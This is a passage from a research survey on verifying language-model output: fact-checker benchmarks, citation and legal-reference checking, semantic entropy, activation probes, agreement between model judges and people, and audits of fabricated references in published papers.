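Even a checker that interprets text well can fail if it looks at the wrong passage. For example, a program that retrieved page 437 of Nagel's paper but not page 446 could easily miss the summary's mistake about physicalism.

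Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much harder it is for a model to check a claim when it must also find the deciding passage. They collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against pages from an approved list of sites. Six models then judged the claims, and the researchers scored them on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when they received the deciding passage, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find it among excerpts from up to ten pages. Scores fell less for the two commercial models than for most of the small open ones.

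The text around a claim can also mislead a checker. When Niwa and colleagues showed one of the open models the full answer that a claim came from, the share of claims it labelled "supported" rose from 54% to 93%, although its instructions were to judge only the claim. The other open models had the same bias, apparently because they treated the rest of the answer as evidence. The commercial models changed much less. An automatic checker should therefore receive the source and the claim, with enough context to make the claim clear, but not the whole surrounding paragraph.

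More searching doesn't always help. *CaseFacts* (2026) tested models on 6,294 legal claims and found that unrestricted web search made them less accurate than no search, because they retrieved precedents with no authority. A search for bixonimania could also have misled a model by retrieving sources with no authority.

Checkers most easily misread a search that finds no evidence. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims in encyclopedia articles that a model had written from memory. Outside sources confirmed 94% of the claims about well-known subjects but only 56% of those about obscure ones, and they showed under 2% to be false in both groups. The sources didn't settle the rest. The paper concludes that the model did not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, but the data don't establish this, because nobody knows how many of the unsettled claims are false. The correct verdict on those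 claims is "no evidence found", which many checkers can't give because their only labels are "supported" and "unsupported".

### How much gets past the best checkers

LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for entailment checks, has 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets. Each claim comes with a source document and a human label. The benchmark ranks systems by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing scores 50%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 79.5%, matching the best published result.

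Hobbs and Hinson's system has two fast commercial models answer questions about each claim and, in about four cases out of five, also uses a larger general-purpose model. It counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. They also tested each model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.5% | 77.5% |
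| Fast model A alone | 89.5% | 67.8% |
| Fast model B alone | 89.0% | 66.6% |
| Large model alone | 79.7% | 79.5% |

The large model alone did about as well as the full system, and the small difference in their balanced accuracy could be due to chance. The full system's main advantage is that it stores the answers behind each verdict, so a person can review them.

Suppose an article makes 100 claims and 10 of them are unsupported. At the full system's rates, it would catch about 8 of the 10 and also flag about 16 of the 90 supported ones, so two out of three warnings would be false alarms. The warnings would still be useful, because an editor could look closely at 24 claims instead of 100, but a warning alone is not enough reason to delete a claim. Results were also much worse on ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions from experts and one of the datasets closest to scholarship, where all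 the leading systems scored about 60%.

Those tests supply the source document. Checkers miss more unsupported claims when they also have to split the text and find their own evidence. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of unsupported claims that each system wrongly passed on a human-labelled dataset. The share was 66% for SAFE, 50% for VeriScore (a later program that extracts only verifiable claims) and 47% for FActScore. The paper's own system, which groups related claims and searches once for each group, had the lowest share, at 36%. Claude Opus 4.8, judging without any search, passed 42%. EAVer's result came from a model with only eight billion parameters, so a larger one trained in the same way might do better. For now, if one of these programs finds no unsupported claims in a text, that is weak evidence that there are none.

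### Checking references

A reference needs its own checks for whether the cited work exists, whether the details given for it are right, and whether it says what the text cites it for.

A database with good coverage can show whether a cited source exists. *NitiBench+* (2026) checked the sections of Thai law that models cited from memory against a collection of statutes. It excluded citations that couldn't be checked this way, such as those to repealed laws whose text was missing from the collection, so gaps in the collection didn't count as inventions. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. A smaller model, GLM 5.3 Flash, invented 14.9%. Statutes are an easy case, however, because their sections usually run in numerical order, so a model that guesses "section 40" of a real law will often name a section that exists. Scholarly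 works have no such sequence, and no single catalogue lists them all. In an audit of millions of references, even a low rate of false alarms would flag many real works as invented.

A reader or a program can check a citation's details by comparing its author, title, year, venue, volume and pages with an authoritative record. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search for the bibliographic entries of 931 real papers. The models got 83.6% of the fields right but only 50.9% of the entries entirely right. If errors fell at random across about eight fields per entry, only about 24% of entries would be entirely right, so the errors must cluster. Some entries had the wrong author, title and venue together because the model had described a different paper. Others had a single error, such as a wrong page number.

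Accuracy was also 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which suggests that the models relied heavily on memory even when they could search. When ordinary software fetched the official record and the model revised its entry to match, 78.3% of entries were entirely correct. A checker must also allow for different versions of a paper, since a preprint and the later journal article can have different dates that are both correct.

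The hardest thing to check is whether the cited work supports the claim. Catalogues record a work's year and publisher but not what it argues, so the checker needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall, and must then find and interpret the relevant passage. A misused reference is usually on the right topic, since the writer or model would not otherwise have chosen it, so vocabulary shared by the work and the claim is weak evidence of support.

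*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when a cited passage does not support a claim. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and either replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations received the text of the cited material and judged whether it supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page because it discussed the same legal topic. They caught more of these errors when told to verify support on the cited page, but they also rejected more valid citations. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with 84% to 88% of Verma's labels, so some of the "wrong" pages may support the claim, though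 too few to explain the gap.

### LePhantomCite

Verma gave the models the cited text, but in LePhantomCite, a benchmark introduced in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), models must look it up themselves. The benchmark has 1,300 short legal texts containing 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty. Of these texts, 1,000 are excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 texts are language models' statements of what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand against Westlaw, a subscription database.

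Five models were tested as agents that could search the web, read court opinions, and look up citations in CourtListener, a free database of those opinions. Each agent had up to 30 steps per text. GPT-5 found the most errors.

| Error | Number in the dataset | Share that GPT-5 found in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 158 | 100% |
| The case name and the citation belong to different cases | 189 | 100% |
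| The page number is wrong | 177 | 52.8% |
| The quotation is not exact | 167 | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the claim | 416 | 83.2% |

With tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors overall, up from 58.2% without them, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were faulty. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. GPT-5's results would be better for a law clerk who must not miss anything, but a reader with only an hour to check flags would get more from Claude Code's.

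The perfect score on non-existent cases probably overstates how well agents would do on real filings. To make sure these citations were false, the researchers used court reporters (the series that publish decisions) that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, but chatbots usually name a real series when they invent a case. The agents scored low on page numbers because free databases often lack the official ones. About 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

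The benchmark also shows that a checker can wrongly flag genuine citations if it treats a failed search as proof of an error. The test texts contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of those it did not flag in other ways, such as finding another opinion that cited the same case. Its flags also led Liu and colleagues to more than ten typing errors in the original briefs.

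### Asking the model again

Some methods need no source. The simplest is to ask the model the same question several times, since a model that is guessing will tend to give different answers. Comparing exact wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because "1974" and "It came out in 1974" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a measure that Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, avoids this by first grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. The entropy is then

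SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*),

where the sum runs over the groups and *p*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. In the simplest version, this is the share of answers that fall in the group.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when Nagel's bat paper appeared. Six answers amount to 1974, three to 1979 and one to 1986. The entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30.

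The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and log₂ 10, or about 3.32, if all ten differed. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58, the highest possible for three answers.

High entropy can also be a false alarm. "Name an objection to Nagel's argument" has many good answers, and a model might give a different good one each time. To check an essay, someone has to turn each claim into a question with a definite answer, which is difficult when the claim depends on its context. The method also requires access to the model, and a reader who has only the finished text may not know which model wrote it or what the prompt was.

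Above all, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats. LePhantomCite includes 300 model-written statements from an older dataset, in which models were asked about each case twice and agreement between the two answers was taken as a sign that the answer was sound. Of the 300 statements, 115 passed this test, but when Liu and colleagues checked all 300 by hand, only 42 were right. Even if all 42 were among the 115 that passed, the other 73 (63%) were wrong. This rate won't carry over to current systems, because the models were older, the questions were hard and two samples are very few. But extra samples would not help detect a mistake that the model has learned thoroughly.

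### Reading the model's activations

A probe looks for signs of error inside the model instead of in its answers. To build one, a researcher feeds the model many statements already known to be true or false and records its internal activity for each as a long list of numbers, *h*. A simple classifier then learns a weight for each number, and computes

*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. If *w*·*h* + *b* comes to 2 for a new statement, the probe estimates an 88% chance that it is true. At −2, the estimate is 12%. This is much cheaper than sampling, because the model has to process the statement only once.

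Probes rely on internal signals like those that *The Geometry of Truth* found. These signals often don't carry over to new kinds of question, so a probe trained on capitals and birthdays may not work on interpretations of Nagel. A probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies like Anthropic and OpenAI do not give to readers of a chatbot's answer.

Like semantic entropy, a probe will tend to pass a falsehood that the model has learned as fact, because the internal signal may look the same as for a truth. Neither method tests whether anything supports a claim. Both would probably pass the sentence about where Nagel's paper appeared, which is true and well known, even if the user had asked the model to use only the supplied pages. They are best used to choose which claims to look up first.

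### When a model is the judge

Nearly every automatic method above relies on a language model to decide whether evidence supports a claim, so its results are only as good as that model's judgment. The usual test is to compare the model's judgments with people's. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three models with two people, who each labelled a separate sample of about 100 claims. The models agreed with one person on 80% to 90% of claims and with the other on 90% to 95%. In a trial round, the two people agreed with each other on 88% of 49 claims, so on this task the best models agreed with a person about as often as another person did.

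The models that disagreed with people did so in different directions. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, marking them as overstated or otherwise unsupported. Grok 4.1 Fast was too lenient, missing 14 unsupported claims and raising 6 false alarms on the same sample. A developer could therefore make a product look better by choosing a more lenient judge.

Assessors agree less on specialised material. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) had two people and two models assess 100 outputs from systems that check biomedical claims. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, and agreement among the four was low on every question. One model hardly agreed with either person about which verdicts were correct. The two people also disagreed on some items, which the paper left unresolved instead of letting a model decide.

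A high rate of agreement can be misleading when errors are rare, because two judges that accept nearly every claim will agree on most of them even if they flag different ones. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger had two models look for misused qualifiers in claims from biographies. One flagged 1.34% of the claims and the other 1.08%. They agreed on almost 99% of claims, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.41. These figures imply that, out of every 1,000 claims, one model flagged about 13 and the other about 11, but only about 5 were the same, so the models mostly disagreed about which claims were faulty.

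Using two judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of unsupported claims and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9%. If they were trained on much the same text and both miss claims with the same confident phrasing, the share missed by both could be close to 30%. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) paired a specialised entailment model with each of three language models on scientific claims. When the two agreed, they were right for 78% to 91% of claims, depending on the language model, which was better than either did overall. Hobbs and Hinson got a better result by also requiring confidence. When both of their fast models confidently accepted a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this settled only a fifth of the claims.

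The risk of shared mistakes is greatest when a model grades text written by the same model, or a closely related one, without a source to consult. Giving the judge the source reduces this risk. So does using a judge from a different developer, though models from different developers still learn from many of the same web pages. People who spot-check the results should include claims the judge accepted, because reviewing only the flagged ones will reveal false alarms but not the unsupported claims the judge missed.

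## How many invented references have entered the scholarly record?

Checking whether a cited work exists is easier than checking anything else about a reference, and a program can do it across millions of papers. Two teams did this in 2026. One estimated that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The other found 4,046 in biomedical papers published over about three years. Both saw a steep rise from mid-2024. Much of the difference between their totals comes from which references they could check.

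### An estimate from four collections

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections, dating from 2020 onwards. Three of the collections hold preprints and working papers, and the fourth, PubMed Central, holds journal articles in medicine and biology.

| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
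|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (a random 10% of papers) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last number must have been scaled up to all of PubMed Central, since 0.27% of a month's references in the sample would be fewer than 1,000. PubMed Central therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total.

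Software searched for each reference's title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of scholarly work, allowing for small differences in spelling. It found 95.1% of the titles. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed references to news stories, government reports and other non-academic material, and extracted the title again where the software had garbled it. That left 1.54% of references unmatched, which the team looked up in Google Scholar.

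Some real works still have no match at this point, such as articles in other languages whose titles the author translated. So Zhao and colleagues don't treat every unmatched reference as fabricated. They take the share that went unmatched before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a baseline and count only the excess. The equation is in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues. In simplified notation it is

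*U* = α + ε_t + γ_v + η,

where *U* is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one, α is a constant, and ε_t is the excess in month *t* over November 2022. The term γ_v allows for differences between the journals and conferences that the references name, and η is random error. Multiplying ε_t by the number of references in a month gives the estimate for that month. For arXiv in August 2025, 0.39% of about 860,000 references gives the 3,353 in the table.

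The data stop in August 2025, so the figure of 146,932 includes projections for the last four months of the year. The team made these by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly numbers.

The method assumes that ordinary matching errors stayed at their old rate after 2022. The team tested this by having eight students search the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection, without using language models. If the assumption holds, the share of unmatched references that are fabricated should be

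*p* = ε / (ε + *u*₀),

where *u*₀ is the baseline. With a baseline of 0.3% and an excess of 0.39%, for example, about 57% of the unmatched references should be fabricated. The students' results agreed with the predicted share, within the margin of error, in all four collections. That margin is about ten percentage points either way for a sample of 100, so the check rules out a gross error but not a moderate one.

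### A count of individual references

The other team, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, looked for individual fabricated references and published its results as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), the team began with 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references. The team kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, gives each entry.

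CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the team checked references. Software fetched the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details in the reference. If the two disagreed, the reference went through a series of filters, and the software then searched for it in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else.

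They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, rising to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 over the first seven weeks of 2026. The twelvefold rise mentioned in news reports is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

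### Why false alarms could swamp the count

A program that wrongly flags only one real reference in a thousand would raise about 97,000 false alarms on 97.1 million references, or 24 for every fabricated reference that the Lancet audit reported. The two teams dealt with this problem in opposite ways.

Topaz's team counted a real reference as fabricated only if it carried an identifier that led to a different paper, got through the filters and was missing from four databases. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) adds that the team used AI to separate fabrications from differences in formatting, such as informally shortened titles. The team put the system's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references counted are probably real works. That is roughly one false alarm in every 270,000 references, far below one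 in a thousand.

Such strict screening will also discard some fabricated references, and nobody knows how many. The team estimated the system's precision but not its recall (the share of all fabricated references that it finds), as Practical Neurology points out.

Zhao and colleagues accepted a higher rate of false alarms and subtracted it, which let them estimate a total without judging each case. But they can't say which unmatched references are fabricated, so an editor using their results to correct a particular paper would have to check its references again.

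### Why the totals are so far apart

| | Zhao and colleagues | Lancet audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Four collections, mostly preprints | Open-access biomedical papers |
| Period behind the total | 2025, the last four months projected | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References examined | Scholarly references with a title | References with a PubMed identifier |
| What the total is | Estimated excess over the old error rate | Individual references found in no database |
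| Total | 146,932 | 4,046 |

The gap remains when we compare only the rates for PubMed Central, which both teams used, so the larger study's wider range of subjects does not fully explain it. The Lancet audit checked about 39 references per paper, so its rate of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025 was about 0.013% of the references checked. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 is 0.27%, about twenty times as high.

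The requirement for a PubMed identifier probably explains much of this. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if it carried an unrelated paper's identifier. Fabricated references without one were among the 23% that the team set aside. Strict filtering will have removed others, and Zhao and colleagues' excess may include some errors unrelated to fabrication. The students' search broadly confirmed that excess, so the higher rate is probably closer to the truth, and the 4,046 are best read as a minimum.

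A third estimate falls in the same range as the larger one. According to Retraction Watch, *Nature* reported in April 2026 that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI.

All these rates are far below the rates at which models fabricate references when asked for them. Even 0.39% is only about one reference in 256. Authors evidently remove many of the fabricated references or find most of their references without asking a model.

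### Which papers have them

Fabricated references are spread across many papers, most of which have only one or two. In the Lancet audit, this was true of 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. SSRN had a larger rise in these heavily affected papers, of 2 points.

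In extreme cases, most of a paper's references are fabricated. A 2025 paper on surgical techniques for diverting urine, published in a cancer journal, had 18 fabricated references out of 30. The fabricated references fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists and had recent dates. Retraction Watch describes a Springer Nature journal article about mental health after bowel surgery in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist. The author blamed a mix-up and sent a replacement list, which contained more non-existent works, and then another list with real ones.

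Rates of fabricated references are highest in the social sciences and computer science. Among biomedical papers, 16.7 per 10,000 review articles are affected, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types. Doctors and the people who write clinical guidelines often rely on reviews because they can't read every study, so a fabricated reference there can do more damage. The Lancet team also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. Eleven papers published in one surgical journal in 2025 had the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total.

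Zhao and colleagues compared papers that had fabricated references with other papers from the same month and field. On the papers with fabricated references, the last author, who in many sciences is the senior member of the team, had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. People new to a field are less likely to notice that a paper they have never heard of doesn't exist. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of fabricated references, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list.

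By 2025 these authors, who were the most likely to include a fabricated reference, were producing papers much faster than before and had nearly caught up with the comparison group. According to Zhao and colleagues' figures, they published 3% to 27% fewer papers than that group that year, depending on the collection.

### Who gets the credit

In a *Nature* feature excerpted by Longreads (2026), Joe Shockman, who runs the checking company Grounded AI, calls many fabricated references "Frankenstein" citations because they combine pieces of genuine publications. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the company Digital Science says in the same feature that others are entirely made up.

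On arXiv, the authors listed in fabricated references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match anyone with a publication record. Those who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in a comparison set of real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. Some of the extra publications and citations may come from invented authors with common names, who can match profiles that merge several people. To limit this problem, the researchers counted only papers close in subject to the citing paper.

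They also found that the real references in papers with fabricated ones favoured prominent authors too. If a model suggested many of those real references, its bias towards famous names has affected far more references than the fabricated ones. This is an inference, because no record shows which references a model supplied.

References to real papers can also credit the wrong people. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models to supply references missing from biomedical passages. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the listed authors only 52%. It usually kept the real first author and invented the others. Both audits would count such a reference as genuine, because the title exists.

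### How a fabricated reference spreads

Once a paper with a fabricated reference is online, Google Scholar can create an entry for the missing work. The entry is labeled "[CITATION]", which means that Google Scholar found the work only in other documents' citations. Someone who finds the entry by searching for the title may take it as proof that the work exists. If they cite it, the entry shows one more citation and looks more convincing to the next person.

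Invented references can enter the scholarly record without a language model. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced a non-existent work credited to two real researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva, who had written on related topics. Some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People have long copied references from each other's lists, and language models now produce more invented ones for them to copy.

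Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references leading only to an entry of this sort, or to another paper's mention of the title, has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Such references also weaken their check, which accepts a work as real if Google Scholar shows at least three citations to it. The estimate therefore leaves out any fabricated reference that three authors have copied.

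Models could also spread fabrications by learning them from published papers, but there is little sign of this so far. In Topaz and colleagues' test, 50 of the 69 passages had originally appeared in print with a fabricated reference. The models hardly ever reproduced that reference and usually invented a different one. The titles they gave had an average similarity of 0.34 to the printed ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. However, these models had no web search, and one that could search might find the printed fabrication and repeat it.

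### What gets caught, and what gets corrected

Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators don't check reference lists systematically, so they probably rejected these papers for other faults. About 79% of the fabricated references still passed moderation.

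Peer review removes few of the remaining fabricated references. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions and estimated that 85% of the fabricated references were still present. Rates of fabricated references were markedly lower in the tenth of journals with the most highly cited papers and higher in the bottom tenth, but there was no steady trend between them.

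False citations are corrected after publication only if someone notices them. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that on 31 March the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, about a paper in the journal that had falsely cited her and five other scholars. The editor apologised and told her that the paper had been retracted. Richardson praised the editor's care and said she suspects that most such citations are never discovered. A false citation can attribute a view to someone who never held it, and that person may never see the retraction notice.

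In May 2026 the two editors of a higher-education journal published an editorial on academic freedom that contained several fake references. The journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026).

Computer-science conferences have the problem too. Zhao and colleagues cite reports by GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, of more than 50 hallucinations at the ICLR 2026 conference and 100 in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that arXiv has introduced initial sanctions.

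The Lancet team wants publishers to run automatic checks before peer review, screen published papers, and correct or retract those whose conclusions depend on fabricated references. It also wants indexes to show whether a paper's references have passed a check. In an accompanying commentary, the editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara say that authors are responsible for the whole manuscript, including its references.

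False alarms are much less of an obstacle for a journal than for an audit. If a check wrongly flags one in a thousand genuine references, a paper with 40 of them has about a 4% chance of a false alarm, and the author can resolve it by sending a copy of the cited work. Some have proposed requiring authors to submit the full text of every source from the start. That would be more work, especially for books, but it would also let reviewers check whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

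### Are fabricated references a thing of the past?

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's weekly round-up, *Weekend reads* (2026), carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline probably refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings*, by Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford University. They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

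In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to newer models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricated citations, though some models still did. Turner (2026), in a blog post called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the leading models as at or approaching zero.

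Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that, on a trend line fitted across the models, the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less by the end of September 2026. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding could count as expired even if about one citation in nine were still fabricated. Individual leading models did much better than that, and their results are stronger evidence of improvement than the label.

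Topaz and colleagues' test, published only two months earlier, seems to contradict this. The five models in it that came out in 2026 fabricated 35% of their references. The two tests differ in several ways, though:

- Topaz and colleagues' newest models date from May 2026, while Queen and Zou's go up to September.
- A model writing a literature review can choose works that it knows well. In the other test it had to fill a particular gap with full details and an identifier.
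- Most of those gaps had originally held a fabricated reference, so there may be no real paper that fits.

Both results can therefore be right. A current leading model seldom invents a source when it picks its own, but finding a reference to back a particular sentence is harder, and authors often ask for that. A model can respond by declining, as Claude Opus 4.8 did 52% of the time. It fabricated references in 10% of all its responses, the lowest rate in the test, and in 21% of the responses where it gave a reference.

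Better models will take time to affect the published record. The Lancet team puts the usual delay between submission and publication at 100 to 200 days, so a paper that appears in December 2026 may well have been written with a model from the spring. Authors also keep using older and cheaper models. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the rise in fabricated references was levelling off by the end of their data. In the Lancet audit, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from 51.3 at the end of 2025 to 56.9 in early 2026. That growth was slower than before, but the 2026 data cover only seven weeks, which is too short a period to establish a trend. There is good evidence that leading models now fabricate fewer references, but a decline in journals is still unproven because neither audit covers papers published after February 2026.

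There is no comparable evidence that misused references are declining. Queen and Zou's result concerns whether the cited works exist, and Topaz and colleagues did not assess whether a real paper supported the passage that cited it. Zhao and colleagues think misuse is the more common problem. References were often unreliable before chatbots too. The Lancet team cites systematic reviews that found errors of some kind in about a quarter of references in medical journals.

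Search tools could replace invented references with real ones that don't support the claims they are cited for. A model that would once have invented a paper can now find a real one on the same topic. If that paper doesn't support the claim, there is one fewer fabricated reference, but the claim is still unsupported and the reference will pass a check against a database.

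## How can an unsupported claim be traced to a language model?

Suppose a published paper makes a claim and cites a work that doesn't exist. A reader may suspect that a language model wrote the passage, that something in the model's context or training led to the claim, or that the model is to blame and the author isn't. Each of these suspicions needs its own evidence. For example, an author can dictate a baseless claim and have a model put it into good English. A test of the prose will then point to the model, although the claim came from the author.

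### Invented references and ordinary human error

*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* suggests that people rarely invent references themselves, and says that no reported cases are known. It may have happened occasionally, since Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warned decades before ChatGPT that cited sources are "occasionally even imaginary" (quoted in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*). An invented reference in a recent paper is still good evidence that a model supplied it to somebody, but because authors copy references from each other, that person may not be the paper's author.

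Zhao and colleagues used the wording of abstracts to estimate how much each arXiv subfield used language models for writing. Subfields with higher estimated use also had more fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44, and the link held for individual papers. Estimated use therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in fabricated references between subfields.

A misused reference is much weaker evidence, because people misused references long before language models existed. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references in medical texts against their sources. The texts dated from 1984 to 2022, so nearly all predate ChatGPT. In 16.9% of cases the text got the source wrong, and in 8.0% of cases the error was serious. One paper made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's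 syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate did not change over the period.

If each citation has an 8% chance of a serious error, independently of the others, a paper with 40 citations has a 96% chance of containing at least one. Finding such an error is therefore almost no evidence that a model was involved.

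### How much of the rise is new

For fabricated references, we can estimate how many would have appeared anyway. The Lancet audit found about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. If the background rate *r*₀ stayed constant while the total rose to *r*₁, the new share is

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁ = (56.9 − 4) / 56.9 ≈ 93%.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many cases of a disease are due to an exposure such as smoking. It gives a share of the total and can't pick out individual cases. It also doesn't establish that models caused the rise, and Practical Neurology reports that the Lancet team said its audit could not determine the cause. Several things remain open:

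- **Paper mills.** These businesses may have grown for other reasons. If they had raised the background to 16 per 10,000, the new share would be 72%. But paper mills can use models too, so some of their fabricated references also come from models.
- **Indexing.** The audit's authors mention changes in which journals the index covers. Adding journals with weaker checks would raise the rate even if no author behaved differently.
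- **Model use in 2023.** Some authors were already using chatbots that year, and Zhao and colleagues' unmatched references had begun to rise. If models caused half of the 2023 rate, the true background was 2 per 10,000 and the share due to later causes and models together is 96%.

The 93% could therefore be too high or too low, but the background would have to grow about sevenfold to account for half of the current rate.

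The same calculation would be of little use for misused references. Suppose a new survey found errors in 20% of citations, up from 17% in older studies. Only about 16% of those errors would be new, and the older results vary so widely that the rise could easily be due to chance.

### Words that became popular

Researchers have applied this reasoning to vocabulary. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) counted words in the abstracts of journals published by MDPI. "Enhance" appeared in 3.1% of abstracts in 2021 and 11.6% in 2025, so the paper estimates a 0.74 probability that a model explains the word's presence. For "underscores", which rose from 0.1% to 1.9%, the estimate is 0.97.

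An editor who took "enhance" as proof would be wrong about at least a quarter of the abstracts that contain it. Even the 0.97 may be too high, because people pick up words from what they read, which now includes model output. The signal also changes over time. "Delve", once the best-known sign of ChatGPT, fell from 0.3% of abstracts in 2024 to 0.1% in 2025.

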